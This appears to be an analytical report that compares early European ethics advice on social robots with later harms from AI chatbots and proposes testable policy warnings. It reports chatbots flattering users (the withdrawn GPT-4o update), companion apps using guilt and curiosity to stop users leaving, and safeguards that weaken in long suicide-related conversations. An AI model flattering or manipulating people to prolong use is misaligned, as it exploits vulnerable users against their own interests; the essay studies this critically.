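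On deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an earlier version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 77% of the time, and an updated version did so 91% of the time. For psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27% to 92%. Real conversations are mostly easier than those in the test, but the low starting point shows how little the company had trained the model to handle such conversations.

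Long conversations are part of the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so a model may first suggest a helpline but much later give an answer it should have refused. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the case of the 16-year-old, the plaintiffs allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

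Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with a world without the companion and also with one in which its makers had designed it more responsibly. The second comparison helps with such cases because nobody can say whether a particular person would have survived without a chatbot, but it is easier to show that a better-designed one would have ended the conversation or alerted someone.

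Denmark's Det Etiske Råd came close to anticipating this problem when it called for extra safety rules for users with dementia. Its members saw that a learning robot depends on consistent teaching, so a confused person might teach it something wrong and the robot might then act on it. They had physical injury in mind, whereas Brooks's chatbot repeated his own mistake to him in more convincing words.

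The Dutch book comes close to raising the problem of how chatbots should respond to a crisis. Its chapter on care discusses how forcefully a robot should act when a patient refuses medicine or leaves the gas on, and whether that would lead to authoritarian robots. Chatbot companies face the same choice when they decide whether to alert a parent or the police. But the care robots in the book were part of a system that included a doctor or nurse. The robot in KSERA, a European project, was meant to warn a doctor if necessary. The book therefore does not discuss what a machine should do when a desperate person confides in it and no carer is responsible for either of them.

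### Tools that became confidants

Allan Brooks began with a question about pi, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video. The boy in the Raine case started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Neither was looking for a companion. In 2025, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the most popular posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They found that about 10% described a relationship that had grown out of practical use, compared with 6.5% who had sought one deliberately. Far more posters had a partner in ChatGPT than in Replika or Character.AI.

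This drift probably happens because people using a general assistant never have to decide to get a companion. Someone who has asked it for a recipe can mention a bad day in the next message, without opening a new account or explaining the app to anyone who sees it on their phone. OpenAI itself was slow to notice. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it said one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

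The Danish definition of relationship technology covers all of this, but the Council did not apply it to software. It came closest in its remark on avatars and artificial identities online, which shows members had noticed that technology without a body could also change how people treat each other. But their advice concerns only robots. They also asked for continuous ethical monitoring of robot technology, which might well have missed chatbots.

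Royakkers and colleagues were closer still. They call chatbots "social virtual robots" and predict in their conclusion that robots will serve as personal digital assistants in social interaction. The book's best description of today's product comes from a 2001 song by the American folk singer John Gorka, quoted at the start of the last section. It includes the line "There is a program you can download now", and the program will dream its user's dreams for a monthly fee. They chose the song for its message about trusting people more than things, and the chapter does not discuss the program.

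In the Dutch book, Royakkers and colleagues devote several paragraphs to whether the law should forbid adults to have sex with robots that look like children, but they do not consider machines that flirt with children. Knox and colleagues recount that in 2025 a journalist found that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after the journalist asked about it.

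### Design that prolongs use

Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014, was explicitly optimised for attention. Its developers measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, and reported in 2020 that they had reached 23. Not every developer does this so directly, but a chatbot can also become better at holding attention when developers choose between versions by testing which one users return to. According to a New York Times investigation in November 2025, OpenAI chose the sycophantic version of GPT-4o over others partly because users in a trial were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that this version was too prone to keeping conversations going. OpenAI says that it does not aim to maximise the time people spend, and in August 2025 it added reminders to take a break.

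*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 real goodbyes from users of six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the companion responded with a tactic that might delay the user, such as suggesting that they were leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by making people curious or angry. One of the six apps, marketed for mental wellbeing, used no such tactics, so companies can avoid them, although the study does not show whether the makers of the other five intended them.

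Knox and colleagues explain what is wrong with this, even when nobody forces the user to stay, by distinguishing between a person's conflicting wishes. A person can want a cigarette and also want to stop smoking, and a product can serve the first wish while defeating the second. Similarly, many people who chat until three in the morning want to continue but also want to be someone who goes to bed.

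The early advisers worried very little about overuse because people soon lost interest in the machines they knew. Royakkers and colleagues therefore treat keeping people engaged as a technical goal that researchers had yet to reach. Only one passage in their introduction goes further, asking how far makers should use the emotional tie between person and machine, and how to prevent abuse of an artificially created bond of trust. These were the right questions, but they are left open, and the pages on entertainment robots do not return to them. Det Etiske Råd mentioned only violent computer games, although by 2009 parents and doctors had been arguing for years about young people who could not stop playing.

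### One company behind every companion

The GPT-4o update also showed how much control a single company can have over an AI that people confide in. Within days, OpenAI changed how the model talked to hundreds of millions of people, and then changed it back. The people who later grieved for GPT-4o had no say in its removal and could not keep a copy, because the model ran only on computers belonging to OpenAI and its partners.

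This dependence has several consequences besides grief. One mistake in training reaches every user at once, whereas carers in different nursing homes make different mistakes. Outsiders may find it hard to investigate a complaint, because the version that gave the answer may no longer exist. And a company that fails financially can end all its users' relationships with the AI on the same day, as happened to users of the Soulmate app in September 2023.

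Robots can also stop working when the company behind them shuts down its servers or runs out of money. In 2019 Jibo, a talking household robot created by Cynthia Breazeal, who had built Kismet, told its owners that the company's servers were about to shut down. In December 2024 the American company Embodied ran out of money and told parents that Moxie, its $800 robot friend for children, would soon stop working because it relied on language models in the cloud. Volunteers and former staff later found a way for some owners to keep it running.

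Royakkers and colleagues had most of the information they needed to anticipate the risks posed by a robot's manufacturer. They criticise the popular picture of the robot as an independent machine and stress that many robots cannot function without the networks that support them. They report that Roxxxy, a talking sex robot first shown in 2010, had five ready-made personalities and a wireless connection through which its maker could send updates. But when they discuss the risks of networked machines in their conclusion, they write about criminals, terrorists and hackers, but not the manufacturer.

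The Danish members also had some warning of this problem. They describe Aibo as a robot dog that Sony formerly marketed, so they knew that its maker had abandoned a machine people had bonded with. Sony kept repairing the dogs until 2014, and in 2015 a Japanese temple held funerals for those that could no longer be repaired.

### What an adviser could have known in 2010

Because of hindsight bias, a fair test must require more than that someone had already raised the problem. An omission counts as avoidable here if the evidence was in print by 2010 and came from a field the advisers were already consulting. The same standard applies to both reports, although the Dutch advisers had two more years.

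The strongest evidence is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for treatment. Weizenbaum concluded that even short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

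Weizenbaum used "delusional" more loosely than a psychiatrist would, since his secretary did not believe that ELIZA was a person. But decades before ChatGPT, his account covered people confiding in software, the privacy of what they tell it and the appeal of automated therapy. Royakkers and colleagues cite ELIZA to discuss whether the program was intelligent, and decide that it was not because its replies became ridiculous as soon as the conversation left its narrow subject. They do not ask why people had told it their secrets, although that matters more for a book about social machines. The Danish booklet does not mention ELIZA, but it refers readers to background articles that the Council had published on a separate website.

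From 2006 to 2010 Yorick Wilks, a British specialist in computers and language, led an EU-funded project called Companions. He imagined a program that would stay with its owner for years, learn about their life through conversation and help them with the internet. It could run on a phone or another object and did not have to look like a person. Wilks modelled it on a Victorian lady's discreet paid companion. One prototype talked with older people about their photographs. He collected the ethical objections in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (2010), but an Oxford discussion paper with the same title had appeared in 2008, before the Danish Council voted. The project worked on care for older people, which was also the Council's subject.

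Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected the two lines of research. She had written about ELIZA and its users since the 1980s and noticed that users often helped the program by choosing questions it could answer well. In *Life on the Screen* (1995) she described how people had become more willing to consider a computer as a therapist. By 2006 she was writing about ELIZA, Furby, Aibo and Paro together, as stages of one development. The Dutch report draws closely on her work and explains that her fear about social robots grew out of long research on young people's phones and social media. It could have concluded that machines without bodies were already the more pressing case, but it applied her worry to robots.

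Research on flattery by computers already existed. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported an experiment in which 41 people worked with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. Even participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they did felt better, and judged both the computer and their own performance more favourably, than those who got neutral feedback. Fogg later wrote *Persuasive Technology* (2003), a textbook on designing computers to change what people think and do, which included a chapter on ethics.

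Young people were also using chatbots. SmarterChild, a program on AOL's and Microsoft's messaging services, reached millions of people in the early 2000s, many of them teenagers. In December 2007 Microsoft shut down a chatbot that played Santa Claus after it brought up sex in a conversation with two girls. These programs were crude and most people used them as jokes, so an adviser who knew them could reasonably have thought that nobody would ever love one.

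### Which omissions were avoidable

The evidence available at the time would not have let anyone predict products like ChatGPT or estimate their reach. Nobody in 2010 knew that a program trained to predict text would become able to talk about nearly anything, or that training it on people's preferences would skew its answers to factual questions. Safety training did not yet exist, so nobody could have known that its effects weaken in long conversations.

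The members of the Danish ethics body could have asked what happens when a vulnerable person confides in a program, and what happens when its maker profits from keeping that person talking. Both questions would have fitted into their recommendations without any forecast about artificial intelligence, since they arise with a program as simple as ELIZA. The booklet was short, so leaving out a few problems was reasonable. Leaving out software altogether is harder to excuse, because the members' own definition of relationship technology included it.

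| Problem | Nearest passage | Evidence in print by 2010 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A Furby repeats what earns cuddles, and Leo finds an odd way to avoid falling (Royakkers and colleagues) | People like computers that flatter them | Partly avoidable: the appeal of flattery was known, its origin in preference training was not |
| Conversations that feed delusions | A confused user may teach a robot the wrong thing (Det Etiske Råd) | Weizenbaum's warning about normal people | Not avoidable in this form, since no program could yet elaborate on a belief for weeks |
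| Failing someone in a suicidal crisis | How forcefully a care robot should act in danger (Royakkers and colleagues) | People confided in ELIZA, and psychiatrists wanted to use such programs | Avoidable as a question |
| General tools as confidants | Avatars and artificial identities online (Det Etiske Råd); chatbots as social virtual robots (Royakkers and colleagues) | ELIZA, Wilks and Turkle | Software companions were avoidable; the drift from a general tool was not |
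| Romantic talk with children | Sex with robots that look like children (Royakkers and colleagues) | The Santa Claus chatbot of 2007 | Partly avoidable, from one minor incident |
| Design that prolongs use | Abuse of an artificial bond of trust (Royakkers and colleagues) | Research on persuasive technology, and the debate on compulsive gaming | Avoidable |
| Dependence on one company | Aibo as a product Sony no longer sold (Det Etiske Råd); Roxxxy's updates (Royakkers and colleagues) | The end of Aibo in 2006 | Avoidable |

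## Which kinds of reasoning held up

The early advisers' claims about how people react to machines mostly held up after the change from robots to chatbots, but the claims they took from the robot industry's plans mostly did not.

### Thirty-six claims and what they rested on

The verdicts on robots, pretence, human contact and regulation cover 36 claims that official advisers made or passed on. They exclude Sparrow and Sparrow's claim about delusion, because the two wrote as independent philosophers. Most of the claims rest on one of five foundations: human psychology, the plans of companies and ministries that promoted robots, the needs of the care sector, an analogy with games or online media, or ideas about law and responsibility. Four forecasts by Royakkers and colleagues have their own row because they rest instead on the defects of existing machines and on what households had bought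 before.

Claims with mixed verdicts, such as the one about reminding users that they are talking to a machine, count as partly borne out.

| Reasoned from | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Cannot be judged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people respond to machines | 3: simple machines win affection; people respond as if to a mind while knowing better; attention creates attachment | 5: users feel no duty to the machine; age and circumstances decide how far it misleads; pretence can do good; makers can exploit attachment; children are most exposed | 0 | 0 | 8 |
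| Plans of robot makers and ministries | 0 | 3: relationship robots become everyday; nobody needs a keyboard; consumer market from 2020 | 4: butler robot; Korean households; Japanese market; Japanese workforce | 0 | 7 |
| Existing machines and past sales | 2: no robot in every home by 2015; social robots stay gadgets | 0 | 2: few cleaning robots; good dialogue is decades away | 0 | 4 |
| Needs of care and therapy | 2: care robots spread slowly; they do not end staff shortages | 2: machines reduce human contact; robots help autistic people learn social skills | 0 | 3: managers cut human care; relatives feel less obliged; human care comes to mean company | 7 |
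| Analogy with games, phones and the internet | 1: machines pass on intimate data | 0 | 1: data is safe if only the user can send it | 2: users become selfish; social skills erode | 4 |
| Law and responsibility | 0 | 4: reminders protect users; nobody knows who answers for learned behaviour; existing rules mostly suffice; children may need protection | 0 | 2: physical limits prevent harm; legal doubts hold back care robots | 6 |
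| All | 8 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 36 |

Claims about how people respond to machines held up better than claims from the robot makers' plans. Of the 15 claims in these two rows, four failed, all of them from the plans, and no claim from the plans came fully true. If the four failures had fallen at random among the 15 claims, all four would have come from the plans only about once in 39 times.

That calculation wrongly treats the claims as independent. Of the 36, 20 came from the Danish booklet, 13 from publications by the Rathenau Instituut, and only three from the British and French texts. The writers knew the same few machines and much of the same research, and several verdicts depend on the same fact, that companions arrived as software. The table therefore provides much less evidence than 36 separate tests would.

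The form of a claim matters as well as the reasoning behind it. Six of the seven failed claims were forecasts of when or how widely people would use a machine. The psychological claims mostly describe what people tend to do, which is easier to get right. Two claims in the robot makers' plans had no date, and both came partly true. The advisers put no dates on their psychological claims, so nobody can fully separate the effect of good reasoning from that of cautious wording.

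The sorting is also debatable. Someone could class the warning about selfishness as psychological, since robot researchers first raised it, and that row would then include a claim nobody can judge. Moving the doubtful cases changes the numbers slightly, but the psychological row still has no failed claims.

Seven claims have no verdict, four because nobody has collected the right evidence and three because the machines they concern remained too rare or too limited to test them. This gives only modest support to Nordmann's complaint that ethicists spend their time on situations that never arise.

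### Why some foundations lasted

People responded to the chatbots of 2026 much as they had to ELIZA in 1966, although the technology had changed enormously. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked and still wanted privacy while using it, and many Replika users describe having feelings for a chatbot they know is a program. A finding about how people responded to Aibo, a robot dog, could therefore apply to a product that had almost nothing in common with it.

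The psychological claims held up less well where they were based on a fact about one machine rather than a fact about people. For example, Aibo's owners felt no duty to care for it, but Aibo could not plead for attention in words, as companion chatbots do.

The plans of robot makers failed for a more obvious reason. Companies and ministries write roadmaps to attract money and to persuade suppliers to invest at the same time. These roadmaps describe what will happen if everything goes well, and their writers rarely lose anything when a predicted date is missed. The plans predicted what people would want better than what they would buy. Many people did want a machine they could talk to in everyday language, but they got it on a phone instead of in a robot.

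Royakkers and colleagues distrusted the promised dates, which served them well for home robots. They were wrong twice, about cleaning robots and about dialogue, because both times they expected a current defect to last. Someone who doubts promised dates also needs to ask which single improvement would make that doubt wrong.

The care brief led to two of the best forecasts in the table, because the Dutch researchers knew how insurers, managers and nurses deal with new equipment. But it was a poor guide to who would want company from a machine, because researchers studying staff shortages had no reason to consider teenagers doing homework or adults at work.

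Analogies worked when the same process operated in both cases. The Council's comparison of robots with an online shop's cookies held up because companies can use both to profit from personal data. Its comparison of one-sided relationships with violent computer games was less useful because researchers had not settled whether such games make players more aggressive. The comparison therefore left the question about one-sided relationships open too.

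Questions of law and responsibility remained relevant because they do not depend on what a machine looks like. The proposed remedies, such as limits on a machine's strength, held up less well because the advisers had designed them for robots. This difference supports Brey's view that claims about how a technology works need less forecasting than claims about its uses.

### Five later reports

Between 2020 and 2026, official bodies in Germany, France and the Netherlands returned to the subject. It is too early to judge most of their warnings, but their reports show whether they kept the reasoning that had worked for earlier bodies.

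Care was the first topic to come up again, in March 2020, when the German Ethics Council published its opinion on robots in nursing. The opinion begins with the 3.4 million people in Germany who needed care in 2017 and the shortage of staff to look after them. It repeats three points from the earlier reports: robots should add to human care and not replace it, people treat a robot as a partner even when they know it is a machine, and lawmakers should review liability for robots that learn.

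They also repeated an old mistake by judging it unlikely that social robots able to process language would be used in practice in the foreseeable future, because many patients speak unclearly and the machines would be expensive. This prediction still largely holds for robots in nursing homes. But OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3 four months later, and within three years millions of people were talking to ChatGPT.

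The German members added a warning that the Danish Council and CERNA had missed. They wrote that if a patient projects strong feelings onto a robot, its breakdown or replacement could cause disappointment or, at worst, a depressive episode. The distress of Replika's users in 2023 and GPT-4o's users in 2025 fits this warning well, although the German members were not discussing such products. The warning rests on psychology and would apply to any machine that someone can lose.

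France's committee on digital ethics, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), started from language instead of care. Its call for public contributions, *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels* (2020), presented the project as a continuation of CERNA's work. Its opinion, *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), covers any machine that converses with people in speech or writing, including one built into a phone or a robot. It discusses GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, and its history of chatbots includes ELIZA, which the Danish booklet omits.

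CNPEN kept CERNA's interest in how people project human qualities onto machines, and used it to assess the most popular safeguard, telling users that they are talking to a machine. Members recommended this but warned that it cannot remove every effect, because some people become emotionally involved even when they know. Later evidence on reminders points the same way. CNPEN also reported that some people find it easier to trust a chatbot than a person with intimate matters, because they expect no moral judgement from it. The German care brief obscured this by citing a survey in which people accepted help from a robot less readily the more intimate the task became.

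CNPEN's main addition was its discussion of manipulation. Members asked whether an attempt to influence users serves the developer, the user or the community, and wanted makers to obtain consent that users can withdraw at any time. The consent rule applies when influence is part of a product's intended use, so it would not have covered the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw from GPT-4o in 2025, which was an unintended result of training. CNPEN also recommended that users be able to flag unwanted expressions, but this would have helped little because people rarely object to praise.

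CNPEN's members also wanted the ethical work to continue within three to five years, since the technology was changing so fast. COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national research organisation, CNRS, continued it three years later with *The Phenomenon of Attachment to 'Social' Robots* (2024). The committee's working group included Raja Chatila, one of Grinbaum's co-authors on CERNA's work. It counted chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI as social robots and endorsed the earlier recommendations of CERNA and CNPEN.

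The French CNRS Ethics Committee also thought that a physical robot invites less private conversation than a virtual one, because it moves around among other people. By contrast, Royakkers and colleagues in the Netherlands had considered the body a social robot's great advantage in 2012. The committee named constant agreement with users as a cause of dependence a year before GPT-4o became notorious for flattery, although it attributed the agreement to programming and not to training on users' approval.

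They were unusually direct about their own profession. They wrote that public researchers who study how to make machines more engaging contribute to attachment, and that few have considered the consequences. In one footnote they suggest that people who design such machines appear to be immune to attachment, but in the next they cite Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient, which suggests the opposite.

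COMETS repeated the fear that users will come to prefer machines and withdraw from other people. It conceded that there was little firm evidence, and asked for large, long-term studies and an observatory to collect data. CERNA had also asked for research, but COMETS specified what researchers should track, including users' emotional states, decisions and relationships with other people.

In its second opinion, *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026), the German Ethics Council warned that an emotional bond with a chatbot can create dependence and make a young person more vulnerable to harmful advice. The Council also found a gap in EU law, since the Digital Services Act covers platforms that publish users' content, which leaves out most chatbots. It recommended similar protection for minors who use generative AI.

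The evidence for dependence is weaker than the warning suggests. It comes from a survey in which young people under heavy psychological stress showed more attachment to chatbots. As with the surveys of lonely users, the stress may have come before the attachment.

A second warning in the same opinion is a better model because it gives a condition and an effect that researchers can measure. Members wrote that if governments restrict social media but not chatbots, young people may turn to chatbots for information and emotional support. Researchers could test this in Australia, which has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. The results will be hard to interpret because many Australian teenagers have found ways round the ban and chatbot use is rising in most countries anyway. Comparing under-16s with teenagers just over the age limit would help.

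The German Council's main safeguard still relies on a responsible adult near the user. Parents would set a child's age on the device and decide which services to allow, with on-device age checks as a second barrier. Members recognised that some parents will not do this and that many chatbots can be used without an account. The Danish Council's safeguards for people in care had a similar weakness once companions moved onto private phones.

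The Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?"), published in 2026 at the request of the Dutch interior ministry, took the widest view. Its researchers held two day-long panels of 48 citizens each and 14 shorter sessions with about 130 people in all, including secondary-school pupils and people with mild intellectual disabilities. The report distinguishes technology that connects people, technology that helps someone practise for contact with others, and technology that becomes the other party in a relationship. Participants were fairly open to the first two uses and uneasy about digital friends and partners.

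Members of citizens' panels fear, among other things, losing the ability to cope with contradiction, which closely resembles the "sociale de-skilling" in the 2012 preface. Fourteen years later, there is still no good evidence for this fear. Citizens' panels can show what people value, but not how chatbots affect them. The new concern is about the seller. The Rathenau Instituut compares selling companions to selling human tissue, which the law keeps off the market, and recommends limits on making money from intimate relationships. This is a moral argument, not a prediction, so later events cannot prove it right or wrong.

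The reports about a kind of contact (conversation, attachment or relationships) could consider any adult. The two German opinions each covered one group of people and missed everyone outside it. A healthy adult of 26 or 48, the ages of two people whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI, belongs to neither group. None of the five reports relied on an industry roadmap for its main argument, so advisers seem to have learned to avoid that mistake better than the mistake of covering only one group.

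### Steps for someone drafting a report now

The results suggest an order of work for a council or assessment office.

1. Begin with what people do. Collect observations of how they respond to machines, and note which machine each one comes from. If an observation depends on something the machine could not do, such as complain, say so.
2. Define the subject by what happens between the user and the machine. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, point out that people look for companionship both in apps made for it and in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.
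3. List the people whom the commission leaves out. A brief on old age should prompt a page on teenagers and working adults, even if the page only recommends another study.
4. Use industry plans as evidence of what companies want. Give the author, the purpose and the fate of earlier plans next to any date, and check that the main warnings would survive if the date were wrong by ten years.
5. Ask who gains if the user stays longer, and who can change or withdraw the machine. The early reports paid too little attention to both questions.
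6. Write each safeguard for someone who is alone with the machine at night. If it needs a nurse, a parent or an ethics committee, add one that does not.
7. Give every important warning a condition, an effect, a measure and a date, and name an organisation that could check it.

A precise warning can be useful even when it turns out to be wrong, because a parliament that learns that a feared effect did not occur can drop the rule it based on that fear. The argument about obsolete norms in CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique*, which cites the unexpected spread of civilian drones, applies to rules about products rather than to such warnings.

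An adviser who warns only of what researchers can measure will leave out important harms, such as the humiliation of a person with dementia. Councils can state such concerns as moral judgements rather than forecasts.

### A warning rewritten

A plausible draft sentence such as "AI companion apps may isolate vulnerable young people" would be hard to score. It covers only companion apps, though many teenagers use general assistants instead, and only vulnerable young people, a group that leaves out most users. "May" is compatible with any outcome, and the sentence doesn't explain how the isolation would happen.

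A better version would be: "If a machine that people use for company is built or trained to prolong contact, those who use it most days will see other people in person less after a year than if they had used a version that lets them leave."

The new condition describes a design feature, such as replying to a goodbye with a reason to stay. This follows the advice in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) to focus on features that may reduce young people's agency or foster dependency, instead of treating every emotional exchange with AI as harmful. The condition applies equally to a phone app, a talking toy, a pair of glasses or a robot dog that whines when its owner walks away, but not to a robot seal that only squeaks when stroked. The Danish Council could have written it in 2009, since it doesn't mention language models.

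Comparing two versions of the same product addresses the problem that lonely people may choose companions more often. A company can switch off the features that prolong contact for a random selection of its existing users and leave them on for the rest. Nobody gets a worse product than before, which makes the trial easier to justify than one that gives people a companion they did not ask for. Companies already run such comparisons.

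The drafters then have to decide how large an effect would matter. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation in the American experiment, so a tenth is a reasonable minimum here too. If the standard deviation between people in time spent with others were ten hours a week (an invented figure), the threshold would be one hour a week.

That choice determines the size of the trial. With the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect. For an effect of 0.1, this gives 1,570 people per group. If half of them drop out during the year, the researchers must recruit about 6,300 in total. The 21-day trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games had 183 participants, so it could reliably detect only effects about four times as large,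 and its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence about a loss of one hour a week.

The rules for the verdict belong in the report as well:

| Result by the end of 2030 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A trial of sufficient size finds a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation or more | Borne out |
| The loss appears only in one group, such as users under 18, or fades within the year | Partly borne out |
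| A trial of sufficient size finds a smaller loss or none | Not borne out |
| Nobody runs such a trial, or no product meets the condition | Cannot be judged |

The rewritten warning is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover people who withdraw from friends because of an AI companion that does nothing to keep them using it, or people who grieve when a company changes their companion. Those harms need separate warnings, with different conditions and measures.

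The last row of the table is the most likely outcome unless someone has a duty to measure the effects. Four of the early warnings have no verdict because nobody did so, and the problem continues. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a technology that is moving faster than the research on it. The report it presents grew out of a Stanford workshop for researchers and staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, companies of the kind that could run a trial with 6,300 participants. For an app with 20 million monthly users, that is about one user in 3,000.

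A council could therefore ask parliament to require the trial from any company whose product is widely used for companionship, and to give a regulator access to the results. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has begun to collect evidence in this field, and its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) brings together its research on how people in the UK use AI companions. The regulator could also publish the verdict in 2030, when the council's members will probably have changed.
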